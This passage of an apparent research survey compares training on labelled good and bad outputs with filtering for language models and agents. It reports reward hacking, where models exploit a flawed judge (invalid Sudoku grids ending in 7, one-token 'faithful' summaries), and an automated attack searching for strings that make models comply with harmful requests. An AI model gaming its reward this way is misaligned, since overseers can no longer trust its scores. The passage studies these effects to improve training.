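| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
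| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts as well | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including the tag | 8.4% |

The last step suggests that the tag and the search together more than halved compliance. It doesn't separate their effects or compare the tag with filtering when all else is equal.

When Maini and colleagues added the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, compliance was about 30%, compared with 8% for the model tagged during pretraining. They take this as evidence that labels need to be present from the start. But the gap overstates the effect of tagging early, because the 8% model had also seen the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education in pretraining, and these alone had brought compliance down to 20%.

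### Toxic text without labels

Another possibility is to keep bad text in pretraining, leave it unlabelled and correct the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), using Olmo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters. They trained versions of the model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, with 4chan posts making up from 0% to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text fixed at about 20 billion tokens and trained each version twice.

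The hypothesis was that training on toxic text would give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts tend to share a direction with unrelated ones. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a pattern's direction overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers using the models' internal activations detected toxicity slightly better when the training data included 4chan.

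This makes a correction called inference-time intervention more precise. The developer finds the 30 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose activations best distinguish toxic from harmless text, and shifts those activations in the harmless direction as the model writes. The table compares this steering with other corrections. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the correction has damaged the model more.

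| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| MEDA labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
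| INST labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

Without correction, toxic data made the model more toxic. After the same correction, the model trained with toxic text was much less toxic than the one trained without it, at almost the same loss. About 10% toxic data worked best with steering, and Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the right amount for their own models.

Steering also helped against an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of 200 prompts for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data, a difference small enough to be chance.

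The two labelled models were about half as toxic as the clean model on ToxiGen, but they hardly improved on RealToxicityPrompts and had higher loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the added strings distort what the model learns about ordinary language. Weakly steering the model trained on unlabelled toxic data gave better results on all three measures. However, if the labelled models trained mostly on clean text like C4, they saw few examples of the toxic label, which would put them at a disadvantage.

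4chan posts are also unusually easy to tell apart from the rest of the data. Their style may have served as a label, much as the random strings did in MeCo. Toxic sentences scattered through ordinary documents don't have such a distinctive style, so an explicit label could add more there.

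## Does training on labelled good and bad outputs beat training on the good ones only?

In most published fine-tuning comparisons, training on labelled good and bad outputs beats filtering, which keeps only the good ones. The lead from labelled training tends to be largest when good outputs are scarce. The labelled model often has another advantage, such as more training steps. Filtering did slightly better when every problem in the training set had a right answer to learn from.

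Both methods have the same ideal target, so any difference between their results comes from limited data and imperfect training. Answering the question requires a baseline trained only on the good outputs, which rules out SteerLM's comparison with unlabelled training on mixed data.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from agents that solve problems with a calculator or a search engine. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 attempt each question three times and fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on the attempts. They added to each question a request for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded, or an incorrect one if it had failed. This label is almost the same as the one in Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the same work with more baselines.

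Results in the table are accuracy in per cent unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Model and outputs | Label | Filtering keeps | With labels | With filtering | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Hindsight (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-J and OPT, summaries | Phrase | Preferred answers | Judges preferred 44.0% | Judges preferred 28.2% | Two answers in one sequence |
| Chain of Hindsight | GPT-J and OPT, dialogue | Phrase | Preferred answers | Judges preferred 39.4% | Judges preferred 19.1% | Two answers in one sequence |
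| HIR (Zhang and colleagues) | FLAN-T5-large, own answers to 12 tasks | Instruction | Correct answers | 67.7 | 56.2 | More training steps with labels |
| Quark (Lu and colleagues) | GPT-2-large, own text | Reward token | Best fifth, with top token | Toxicity 0.194, perplexity 12.72 | Toxicity 0.115, perplexity 21.92 | More repetition of good outputs with filtering |
| Quark | GPT-2-large, own text | Reward token | Best fifth, no token | Toxicity 0.194, perplexity 12.72 | Toxicity 0.263, perplexity 14.19 | As above, and no token when sampling |
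| Offline FCP (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, own maths answers | Critique | Correct answers | 28.8 | 30.4 | Critiques also judge clarity and rigour |
| Offline FCP | Qwen2.5-7B, own general answers | Critique | Correct answers | 43.5 | 44.6 | As above |
| Agent tuning (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | Llama 2 7B, 2,000 successes by GPT-3.5 | Instruction | Successes | 64.6 | 55.9 | Six times as many steps with labels |
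| Agent tuning | Llama 2 13B, 5,000 successes by GPT-3.5 | Instruction | Successes | 71.3 | 70.8 | More training steps with labels |
| Agent tuning (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | Llama 2 7B, attempts by GPT-3.5 | Instruction | Successes | 55.9 | 51.0 | More training steps with labels |

### When good outputs are plentiful

Luo and colleagues' offline data had one right and one wrong answer to each problem, so good outputs were not scarce. The base model averaged 27.0% on maths and 38.7% on general reasoning. The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) and the filtered model both improved on this, but the filtered model scored slightly higher.

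Most of the maths gap comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, of which the filtered model solved four and FCP about two. On the other four maths benchmarks, the gap averages about half a point. Still, the filtered model beat FCP on seven of the eight benchmarks and tied with it on the other.

Luo and colleagues expected this order, because FCP learns from every answer and so absorbs noise that a correctness filter removes. Training on the wrong answers brought no visible benefit, though some of FCP's deficit may come from how it was prompted. The filter selected answers for correctness, which is what the benchmarks measure, while the favourable critiques used to prompt FCP also praise clarity and concision.

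Comparison data also contains many good outputs, since one answer in every pair counts as good. Yet Liu and colleagues found that Chain of Hindsight clearly outperformed SFT on the preferred answers. In dialogue, the lead was larger for harmlessness (44.0% against 18.6%) than for helpfulness (34.7% against 19.6%). Keeping only the preferred answers is a weak filter, because each one only has to be better than one other answer. If both are harmful, the model still learns to imitate the less harmful one. SFT on answers rated highly on an absolute scale would have been a stronger baseline.

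Chain of Hindsight also differs from filtering in more than its use of bad outputs. It beat SFT by 15.8 points on summaries and 20.3 on dialogue, and it beat single-label conditional training by nearly as much, 12.7 and 14.7 points. Single-label training was therefore probably only a little better than filtering, though this estimate is indirect because margins against a common opponent don't add up exactly. It suggests that most of the lead over SFT came from the pairs, the varied phrases or the additional text, and that adding labelled bad answers contributed less.

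A further test compared these methods with Koala, a dialogue model fine-tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues trained their models on human comparisons of answers from weaker models. Chain of Hindsight matched Koala in human ratings, but SFT and single-label training both fell well behind it. With those two methods, better answers to imitate evidently helped more than labelled bad ones. A model trained with Chain of Hindsight on both Koala's conversations and the comparison data beat Koala, but the comparison data also added new good answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the bad ones.

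### When good outputs are scarce

The agent experiments vary the number of successes directly and add a third condition that includes failures in the training set without labels, so the model learns from wrong solutions as though they were right. Maths scores are averages over four sets of school problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Task | Model | Successes | Successes only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, labelled |
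|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7B | 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| Maths | 7B | 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| Maths | 13B | 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Maths | 13B | 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 7B | 1,000 | 55.4 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| StrategyQA | 13B | 1,000 | 53.4 | 61.8 | 64.6 |

Adding labelled failures helps in every row, but in maths it helps less when there are more successes or the model is larger. With 5,000 successes and the 13B model, the lead over filtering is half a point, and filtering is slightly better on two of the four maths sets, including GSM8K, the source of the training questions.

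For the 7B model, adding 10,000 labelled failures to 2,000 successes had about the same effect as adding 3,000 more successes (64.6% against 64.2% accuracy), so about three failures were worth one success. For the 13B model, adding the successes helped more, raising accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 67.7% for the failures.

Whether a developer can get those additional successes depends on the task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 had solved 3,233 GSM8K questions after one round of attempts, 4,577 after two and 5,100 after three. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the total rose from 1,620 to 1,950 and then to 2,120. They estimate that even unlimited attempts would leave at least 40% of the HotpotQA questions unsolved. Retrying the same questions therefore produces fewer new successes each round, while the failed attempts are already available for training.

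But these counts also make the largest gain less impressive. One round of attempts on GSM8K produced more than 3,000 successes, so there was no need to train on only 2,000. When the training set had about as many successes as three rounds produced, adding labelled failures gained 3.3 points for the 7B model and 0.5 for the 13B model.

HIR's results also seem to fit the idea that the scarcity of good outputs matters. Zhang and colleagues compared HIR with Final-Answer RL, a filtering method that samples new answers every round and trains only on the correct ones. This method is separate from their fine-tuning baseline. HIR led Final-Answer RL by an average of 25 points on the four tasks where the untrained model was right less than 16% of the time, and by 4.5 points on the other eight.

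More than half of HIR's overall lead over filtering comes from two tasks, Tracking Shuffled Objects with five and with seven objects. Without them, its average lead falls from 11.5 points to 6. A scarcity of right answers can't explain the results on these two tasks, because fine-tuning on the right answer to every training question did no better than guessing. In multiple choice, the right answer also rules out the wrong ones, so HIR's failed attempts contained no information that fine-tuning lacked. HIR must have succeeded on these tasks because of how it trained the model.

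### The label or the extra text?

In the agent experiments, adding failures without labels produced much of the gain over filtering. For the 7B model with 2,000 successes, unlabelled failures added 7.5 points and labels added another 1.2. In the 2025 version, unlabelled failures raised the maths average from 51.0% to 54.9% and labels raised it to 55.9%, so labels account for about a fifth of the gain.

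Imitating wrong solutions can make a model more accurate because most of a failed attempt can be sound. For example, GPT-3.5 failed a question about how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Its plan to convert the units and multiply by the wage was correct, and it called the calculator in the right format. But it multiplied 50 by 60 instead of dividing, and got $36,000. A Llama 2 model that has never used this calculator can learn a lot from that attempt.

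Labelling the failures has a smaller but more consistent effect than adding them. Labels add between 1.2 and 3.4 points in every row of the table, while the effect of adding unlabelled failures ranges from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 8.4. The loss occurs with the 13B model and 5,000 successes, presumably because the model had little left to learn about the format and picked up the errors. In that case, adding labels raised the score from below filtering to slightly above it.

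In AgentHER's less clear-cut test on websites, marking failures as failures brought almost no benefit.

### Failures by a stronger model

GPT-3.5 solved problems much better than the Llama 2 models trained on its outputs. To test how much this gap mattered, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5's successes but replaced its failures with 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model, labelled in the same way.

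| Training data for the 7B model | 2,000 successes | 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| With labelled failures by Llama 2 7B | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| With labelled failures by GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

Training on the weaker model's failures lowered performance by three to six points, even though the failures were labelled. Ideally, they would affect only the model's response to a request for an incorrect solution. The loss shows how far a real model falls short of separating that request from a request for a correct one.

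This result matters for hindsight feedback conditioning because Quark, HIR and FCP all train a model on its own outputs. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B is nearly the same model as the one being trained, so its failures resemble the data these methods would use. Training on GPT-3.5's failures instead lets the smaller model learn from a stronger one. A developer with access to a stronger model's attempts has good reason to keep the failures, but this doesn't mean a model gains as much from its own. Models trained with HIR did gain from their own failures, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

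Other evidence on bad examples is also mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, Aohan Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that including failed attempts made agents worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quantity and quality of the failures. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that in a critical phase of training, one more negative example can raise accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. The paper relates this to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning, which stressed the value of near misses. A failure by GPT-3.5 is more likely to be a near miss than one by a weaker model. Even if negative examples are that valuable, placing a label before the output may not be the best way to learn from them.

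### How much the label reveals

A model can learn much more from a wrong answer to a yes/no question, or to one of HIR's multiple-choice tasks, than from a wrong answer to an open maths problem. This fits the agent results, where the label added about three points on StrategyQA and between one and two and a half on maths. The tasks differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues divided the failures on HotpotQA into two classes by quality, each with its own instruction. For the 7B model, the share of exactly correct answers was 27.4% with successes only, 28.0% with unlabelled failures added, 28.8% with one label for all failures and 29.8% with two. For the 13B model, the figures in the same order were 27.0%, 28.2%, 28.4% and 29.6%. Each figure is an average of five runs. Adding a second label helped more than adding the first, possibly because two labels let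 the model treat a nearly correct attempt differently from a very wrong one. A filter with a single cut-off must either discard the nearly correct attempt or treat it as correct.

However, a richer label isn't enough by itself to beat filtering. Offline FCP performed worse than filtering even though its critiques, while general, are the richest labels in the comparison.

### Equal passes or equal updates

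Comparisons can put filtering, or training on the good outputs only, at a disadvantage whether they fix the number of passes through the data or the number of updates. Adding labelled bad outputs makes the training set larger, so a model trained on both kinds gets more updates in the same number of passes. If both models get the same number of updates instead, the filtered model trains on each good output more often and may overfit.

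In the 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained each model for two passes over its data, in batches of 64 examples. The model trained only on 2,000 successes therefore got about 63 updates, while the one with 10,000 additional failures got 375. The model trained only on successes may not have finished learning. More updates alone aren't enough to raise accuracy, since adding the weaker model's failures led to just as many updates and lowered it. But they may explain part of the gain when the additional text is useful.

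Training settings matter in these experiments. In the 2025 version, which used a lower learning rate and three passes over the data, the 7B model trained on labelled failures averaged 55.9% on maths. With the 2024 settings, the same kind of model trained on 2,000 successes alone also reached 55.9%, though the amount of data may also have differed.

The comparison between HIR and filtering has the same imbalance. Each round makes ten passes through the data, so removing every wrong answer leaves filtering with fewer examples and fewer updates. On Tracking Shuffled Objects with seven objects, the untrained model was right 6.6% of the time, so HIR would begin with about 15 times as many of both.

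HIR's additional loss terms probably don't explain its lead over filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with the same code and settings, which include the entropy term and label smoothing, so filtering probably had them too. Removing either term put HIR far below filtering's 86.7% on Logical Deduction with three objects, which shows that one setting can change a result by far more than HIR's average lead of 11.5 points.

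Quark's test has the opposite problem. If all its versions were trained for the same number of updates, a model trained only on the best of five buckets saw each of those outputs five times as often. Lu and colleagues suspect that this caused overfitting. They tried two such models, one with the top reward token in front of every prompt and one with no token.

| Training data | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word triples |
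|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buckets, with tokens | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Best bucket only, top token kept | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Best bucket only, no token | 0.263 | 14.6% | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 with the token, an even larger drop than for triples. Without the token, which is ordinary filtering, the model did worse than Quark on every measure in the table.

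Lu and colleagues take the last row as evidence that reward tokens are useful, but a token that appears in front of every example carries no information about which outputs are good. The two filtered models should have behaved much alike, so the large difference between them suggests that something else in the training also differed or that results vary a lot between runs. This test therefore doesn't show whether filtering makes the model more or less toxic than Quark does. It does suggest that keeping the other buckets protects fluency and variety, since both filtered models did worse on these.

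A fairer test would use held-out problems to choose the best training length for each method separately. It could also give both methods the same total computation. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating it. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems and generating one answer takes one unit of computation. Generating 1,000 answers and training on all of them once then takes 4,000 units and yields 100 good answers. Filtering trains on only the good answers, so it takes 1.3 units per answer generated. With the same 4,000 units, it could generate about 3,080 answers, about 308 of them good.

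At a success rate of 50%, the same calculation gives filtering only 1.6 times as many good answers. It also understates how slow generation is on real hardware, and someone has to judge the additional answers. If repeated attempts mostly fail on the same questions, as on HotpotQA, the extra generation may produce few new successes. But when there are plenty of new problems, it can make up for much of the data that filtering discards.

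### Filtering more than once

Online methods improve the pool of outputs each round, so a fair comparison is with filtering that also keeps sampling new outputs. HIR's comparison is fair in this sense because Final-Answer RL draws new answers in every round. Quark's filtered models also sampled during training.

FCP's main result comes from its online stage, which raised its maths average from 28.8% to 38.7%, a gain about six times as large as the offline gap between FCP and filtering. Luo and colleagues compared the final model with GRPO and with one round of filtering followed by GRPO, but not with filtering repeated on the same schedule. They point out that training on a model's own samples with the ordinary loss is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which every sample has an advantage of 1. Repeated filtering differs only in giving wrong answers an advantage of 0.

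A baseline trained only on correct answers would need no new components. The model would still generate 8,192 answers at each step and GPT-5-nano would still judge them, but training would discard the ones judged incorrect. If this baseline also reached about 38%, the gain would come from the repeated sampling, and the critiques would add little to accuracy.

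## When does asking for a good output fail to produce one?

Asking for a good output can fail because many labels measure something slightly different from what the user wants, and because a trained model only approximates exact conditioning on "good". If the conditioning is exact and a yes/no label records the outcome the user wants, asking for "good" can't lower the chance of success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this even for tasks with many steps and random events between them.

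### Lucky attempts

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always scores 0.6 and a risky one that scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The training data contain both actions equally often, so their average score is 0.45. Every attempt that scored 1 used the risky action, so a model asked for a score of 1 always takes that action and averages only 0.3. More data wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned which action precedes a score of 1.

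The table shows how the result depends on the label.

| Request | Share of safe actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.45 |
| A score of 1 | 0% | 0.30 |
| A score above 0.5 | 77% | 0.53 |
| "Good", given to each attempt with a probability equal to its score | 67% | 0.50 |
| An action that averages 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |

Russo extends his guarantee to graded scores by giving the good label at random, with a probability equal to the score. Giving it to every score above a threshold comes with no guarantee. Russo illustrates the danger with 100 actions, of which one reliably scores around 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score near 0 or near 1. The reliable action scores above 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile one, so a moderate threshold separates the two more sharply than random labelling and does better. But the reliable action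 scores above 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile one, so asking for a near-perfect score favours the volatile actions.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the score requested and the average score achieved, for a model with unlimited data. Suppose that an action has an unexpected result with probability at most $\epsilon$, that the data reach the requested score with probability at least $\alpha$, and that an attempt lasts $H$ steps. The gap is then at most

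$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The rarer the requested score, the more its occurrences in the data can be due to luck. If actions always have predictable results, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the requested score, provided that score occurs in the data.

One example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows a milder problem. A good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both actions account for the same number of successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each half the time. They count this as a failure because the best policy would always pick the good action. The success rate still rises from 18% to 50%, and a second ideal round would raise it to 82%.

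Labeling each attempt with the average result of acting that way corrects for luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) introduced a method for this called ESPER. It groups attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to an action, then labels each attempt with its group's average score. In the two-action example, attempts would be grouped by action.

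Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer trained on raw scores, in games where the best possible average was 1. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER reached 0.99 and the Decision Transformer 0.80. In the number puzzle 2048, ESPER reached 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. The advantage labels that RECAP gets from its value function should also reduce the effect of luck in robot training.

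### Luck in language models

Writing a single answer involves little luck of this kind. Each token the model picks is always added to the text, so an answer that got a high score from a fixed judge would get it again. Russo notes that imitating successful attempts in this setting reproduces them exactly, whereas an agent in an unpredictable environment can copy the actions of a successful attempt and still get a different result.

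When raters disagree, asking for a high rating can favour answers that were rated highly by luck. Suppose that every rater gives one answer 8 out of 10, while 30% of raters give another answer 10 and the rest give it 4. The divisive answer averages only 5.8, but a request for a 10 produces it because the other answer never earns a 10. Averaging five people's ratings before labelling would largely solve the problem, since the divisive answer would then beat 8 only about 3% of the time. Yes/no verdicts are safer even from a single rater, because conditioning on approval favours answers that more raters approve.

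Luck affects agents' results more, because websites change, tools fail and users respond differently to the same message. A support agent that issues refunds without checking the order will sometimes be right, and a label based on one such conversation would mark the attempt as a success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that asking for a high return favours actions whose best returns are high over actions whose average return is high. A developer can run the same behaviour several times and label it with the average result, but this requires more runs. The experiments on luck use games and simple gambles, so they don't show how often luck misleads language agents.

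### Requests that the data don't support

When a user requests a score higher than any in the training data, the training loss doesn't constrain the model's response. Still, the model in *Decision Transformer* (2021) sometimes beat the best score in its data when asked to, for instance in the Atari game Seaquest. To make such requests safer, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a training term for the best attempts. This term raises their labels by random amounts, beyond the highest score in the data, and trains the model to predict the same actions. A request that is too high should then produce behaviour like the best attempts instead of something arbitrary.

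The top label can also be missing for one kind of prompt while being common overall. Quark makes this likely because it sorts the outputs for all prompts together. Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with scores normally distributed around 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five equal-sized buckets, the cut-off for the top one is about 0.825. About 40% of outputs for easy prompts exceed it, but only about 6 in 10,000 outputs for hard prompts do. With ten outputs per prompt, more than 99% of the hard prompts have no output in the top bucket.

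When a user then puts the top token before a hard prompt, the model has to infer the token's meaning from easy prompts. This may work for toxicity, since polite text looks much the same on any topic. It is less likely to work in maths, where the solution to an easy problem reveals little about how to solve a hard one. Filtering the same pool has the same problem, because its training examples would also come almost entirely from easy prompts.

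Sorting each prompt's ten outputs separately would put two of them in the top bucket, so the top token would mean "best for this prompt", which may still be bad. If all ten were toxic, the model would learn to write toxic text after the top token.

Another remedy is to choose the request separately for each prompt. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) has the model predict which returns are likely, shifts these probabilities towards high returns and samples a target from the result. Suppose that a model with five reward tokens predicts the top one for 0.1% of its answers to a hard prompt, and the others, from second-best to worst, for 4.9%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The developer multiplies these probabilities by factors that rise evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 for the worst token to 55 for the best. Sampling from the rescaled probabilities selects the top token only 1.6% of the time,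 the second-best 28% and the middle one 32%. This method requires a model that has learned to predict labels, which Chain of Hindsight prevents by excluding them from the loss.

For long tasks, the outcome worth asking for may be so rare that no realistic dataset contains it, even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with two branches. Each rewarding step is worth 1 in the good branch and 0.5 in the bad one, but in the data that step is taken only 10% of the time in the good branch and 50% in the bad one. A total reward of 3 requires three rewarding steps in the good branch, which has a probability of 0.001, or six in the bad one, which has a probability of 0.016. A model asked for a total of 3 therefore enters the bad branch about 94% of the time.

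Asking for a high total score would select the good branch only if the bad branch couldn't reach that total. In a task of 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in ten billion reaches such a total. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different attempts, which conditioning on the score of a whole attempt generally can't do. This is a reason to label an agent's individual steps where someone can judge them.

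### Labels that barely change the output

Conditioning on a success label can have little effect when the available actions succeed at nearly the same rate. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and occur equally often in the data. Conditioning on success shifts their shares to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

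He proves that the relative improvement in each state, measured one step ahead, equals the size of the policy change in $\chi^2$ divergence. A developer can compute this divergence from the original and conditioned models on the successful attempts already collected, without sampling or judging new outputs. If it is close to zero, the label has little effect. The equality assumes exact conditioning, however, so a badly trained model could change a lot without improving.

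In other cases, the label should matter but the model ignores it. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that the target return hardly influenced a Decision Transformer's actions, because the network paid little attention to the tokens that state it. They added a component that attends only to the return, which brought the achieved returns much closer to the requested ones. Language models have a similar problem when the prompt and the preceding text already predict the next token well, as in the copying that Chain of Hindsight tries to discourage.

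### Amplifying the label

Classifier-free guidance strengthens a label at the time of use. The technique comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their descriptions more closely. The model predicts the next token twice, once with the label $c$ and once without it, and guidance exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \text{constant}.$$

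The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label has no effect when $\gamma = 0$ and its ordinary effect when $\gamma = 1$, and higher values strengthen that effect. The table applies the formula to the first token of an answer to the clock problem, using made-up probabilities.

| First token | Without label | With "good" | Guidance, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
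| 1605 | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 85 | 10% | 15% | 23% |

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets measures how much a token changes the predicted chance of a good verdict. If an answer were a single token, guidance would sample it in proportion to $p(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)^\gamma$, which is also the target after $\gamma$ ideal rounds of online training. In the earlier example with four answers, setting $\gamma$ to 2 would raise the chance of a good answer from 0.57 to 0.70 without a second round of training. For longer answers, the match is approximate because guidance rescales the probabilities at every token.

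Strong guidance can promote very unlikely tokens. If the label raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, setting $\gamma$ to 3 multiplies the original probability by 1,000 before normalization, and in the table's example the token would end up at about 6%. The tenfold rise may reflect only error in two tiny estimates. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a threshold that excludes tokens with a low probability under the ordinary prompt.

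*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested guidance on language models that had not been specially trained for it. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but its score on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. On maths problems that require written reasoning, weak guidance raised accuracy and strong guidance lowered it. Guidance also nearly doubles the computation because it requires a second prediction. These experiments amplified the prompt itself, so they are only indirect evidence about feedback labels.

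Evidence from policy learning is closer to hindsight training. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on recorded attempts, labelling each action with a state the robot later reached. When they used the policy, they set the label to the state they wanted the robot to reach. Compared with ordinary conditioning, guidance with a strength of 3 raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-mass maze, and from 13% to 37% in a cube-moving task with camera images as input. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

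*GATS* (2024) also reports consistent gains for agents that follow written instructions, with guidance equivalent to a $\gamma$ of 1.5. Both methods need a model that also works without a label, so Frans and colleagues left the label out of 10% of training examples, and *GATS* left it out of 2%. The unlabelled segments in Korbak's pretraining experiments would allow the same kind of guidance.

A conditional model could also contrast its predictions under the label "good" with those under "bad", instead of with those under no label. Sanchez and colleagues call this negative prompting. It uses what the model learned from the labelled bad outputs directly when the model writes an answer. A filtered model has no bad label to use for this contrast, although a developer could compare its predictions with those of the original model.

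Stronger guidance isn't always better. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* warns that high strengths can push a robot's movements to the extremes of what it has learned and make it behave aggressively. In theory, stronger guidance also gains nothing when yes/no labels are error-free, because raising a probability of 0 or 1 to any power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues note this about their own labels but found that stronger guidance could still help in practice, presumably because it compensated for imperfect training.

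### Flawed judges

Conditioning on "good" produces outputs that the judge would label good, including ones it mislabels. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how reinforcement learning can exploit such mistakes. ("Conditional" here means conditioned on a source text, such as a sentence to translate, not on a feedback label.) In one experiment, a small model had to complete Sudoku grids. The judge was a classifier trained on 500,000 grids labeled valid and 500,000 labeled invalid. Of the grids labeled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the training set that ended in 7.

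The classifier correctly labelled 99.3% of the grids in its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tried. Reinforcement learning quickly led the model to exploit this flaw. About 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, yet its average reward was above 0.8. A model trained by ordinary imitation on the grids labelled valid, including the same 500 mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

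The imitating model did better because only 0.1% of its training examples contained the flaw. Conditional training on a fixed dataset has the same protection in the ideal case, since it has the same target as filtering. It also can't produce exploits that never occur in the data, whereas reinforcement learning can discover them. In another of Pang and colleagues' experiments, a summarizer rewarded for faithfulness learned to write summaries of one or two tokens, although the shortest summary in the judge's training data had seven.

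Online training gradually removes this protection. Suppose that one output in 10,000 contains a trick that always wins approval, while every other output has a 10% chance of approval. The trick appears in 0.1% of outputs after one ideal round, 1% after two, 9% after three and 50% after four. The feedback-conditional policy's answers grew shorter, which shows that such a loop can occur in practice.

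Russo shows that if a developer samples new outputs after every update and trains only on those judged good, the average update points in the same direction as in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Supervised training on approved outputs is therefore safer only when the samples come from an older model, and this protection weakens the more often the developer replaces them. The comparison of the feedback-conditional policy with GRPO doesn't show whether online conditional training leads a model to exploit a judge less in practice.

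How high a score the user asks for also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse what happens when a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and the user accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If errors become rare fast enough as they get larger, the expected quality of accepted outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the expected quality eventually falls back to that of unselected outputs.

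For example, suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge mistakenly adds 10 points to one output in 1,000. The top fifth of outputs by score have an average quality of about 1.4. Nearly all outputs scoring above 6 were misjudged, and their average quality is about 0. Asking for the top of five broad buckets is therefore safer than asking for the highest possible score. Strong guidance carries a similar risk. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of frequent extreme scores, but they caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

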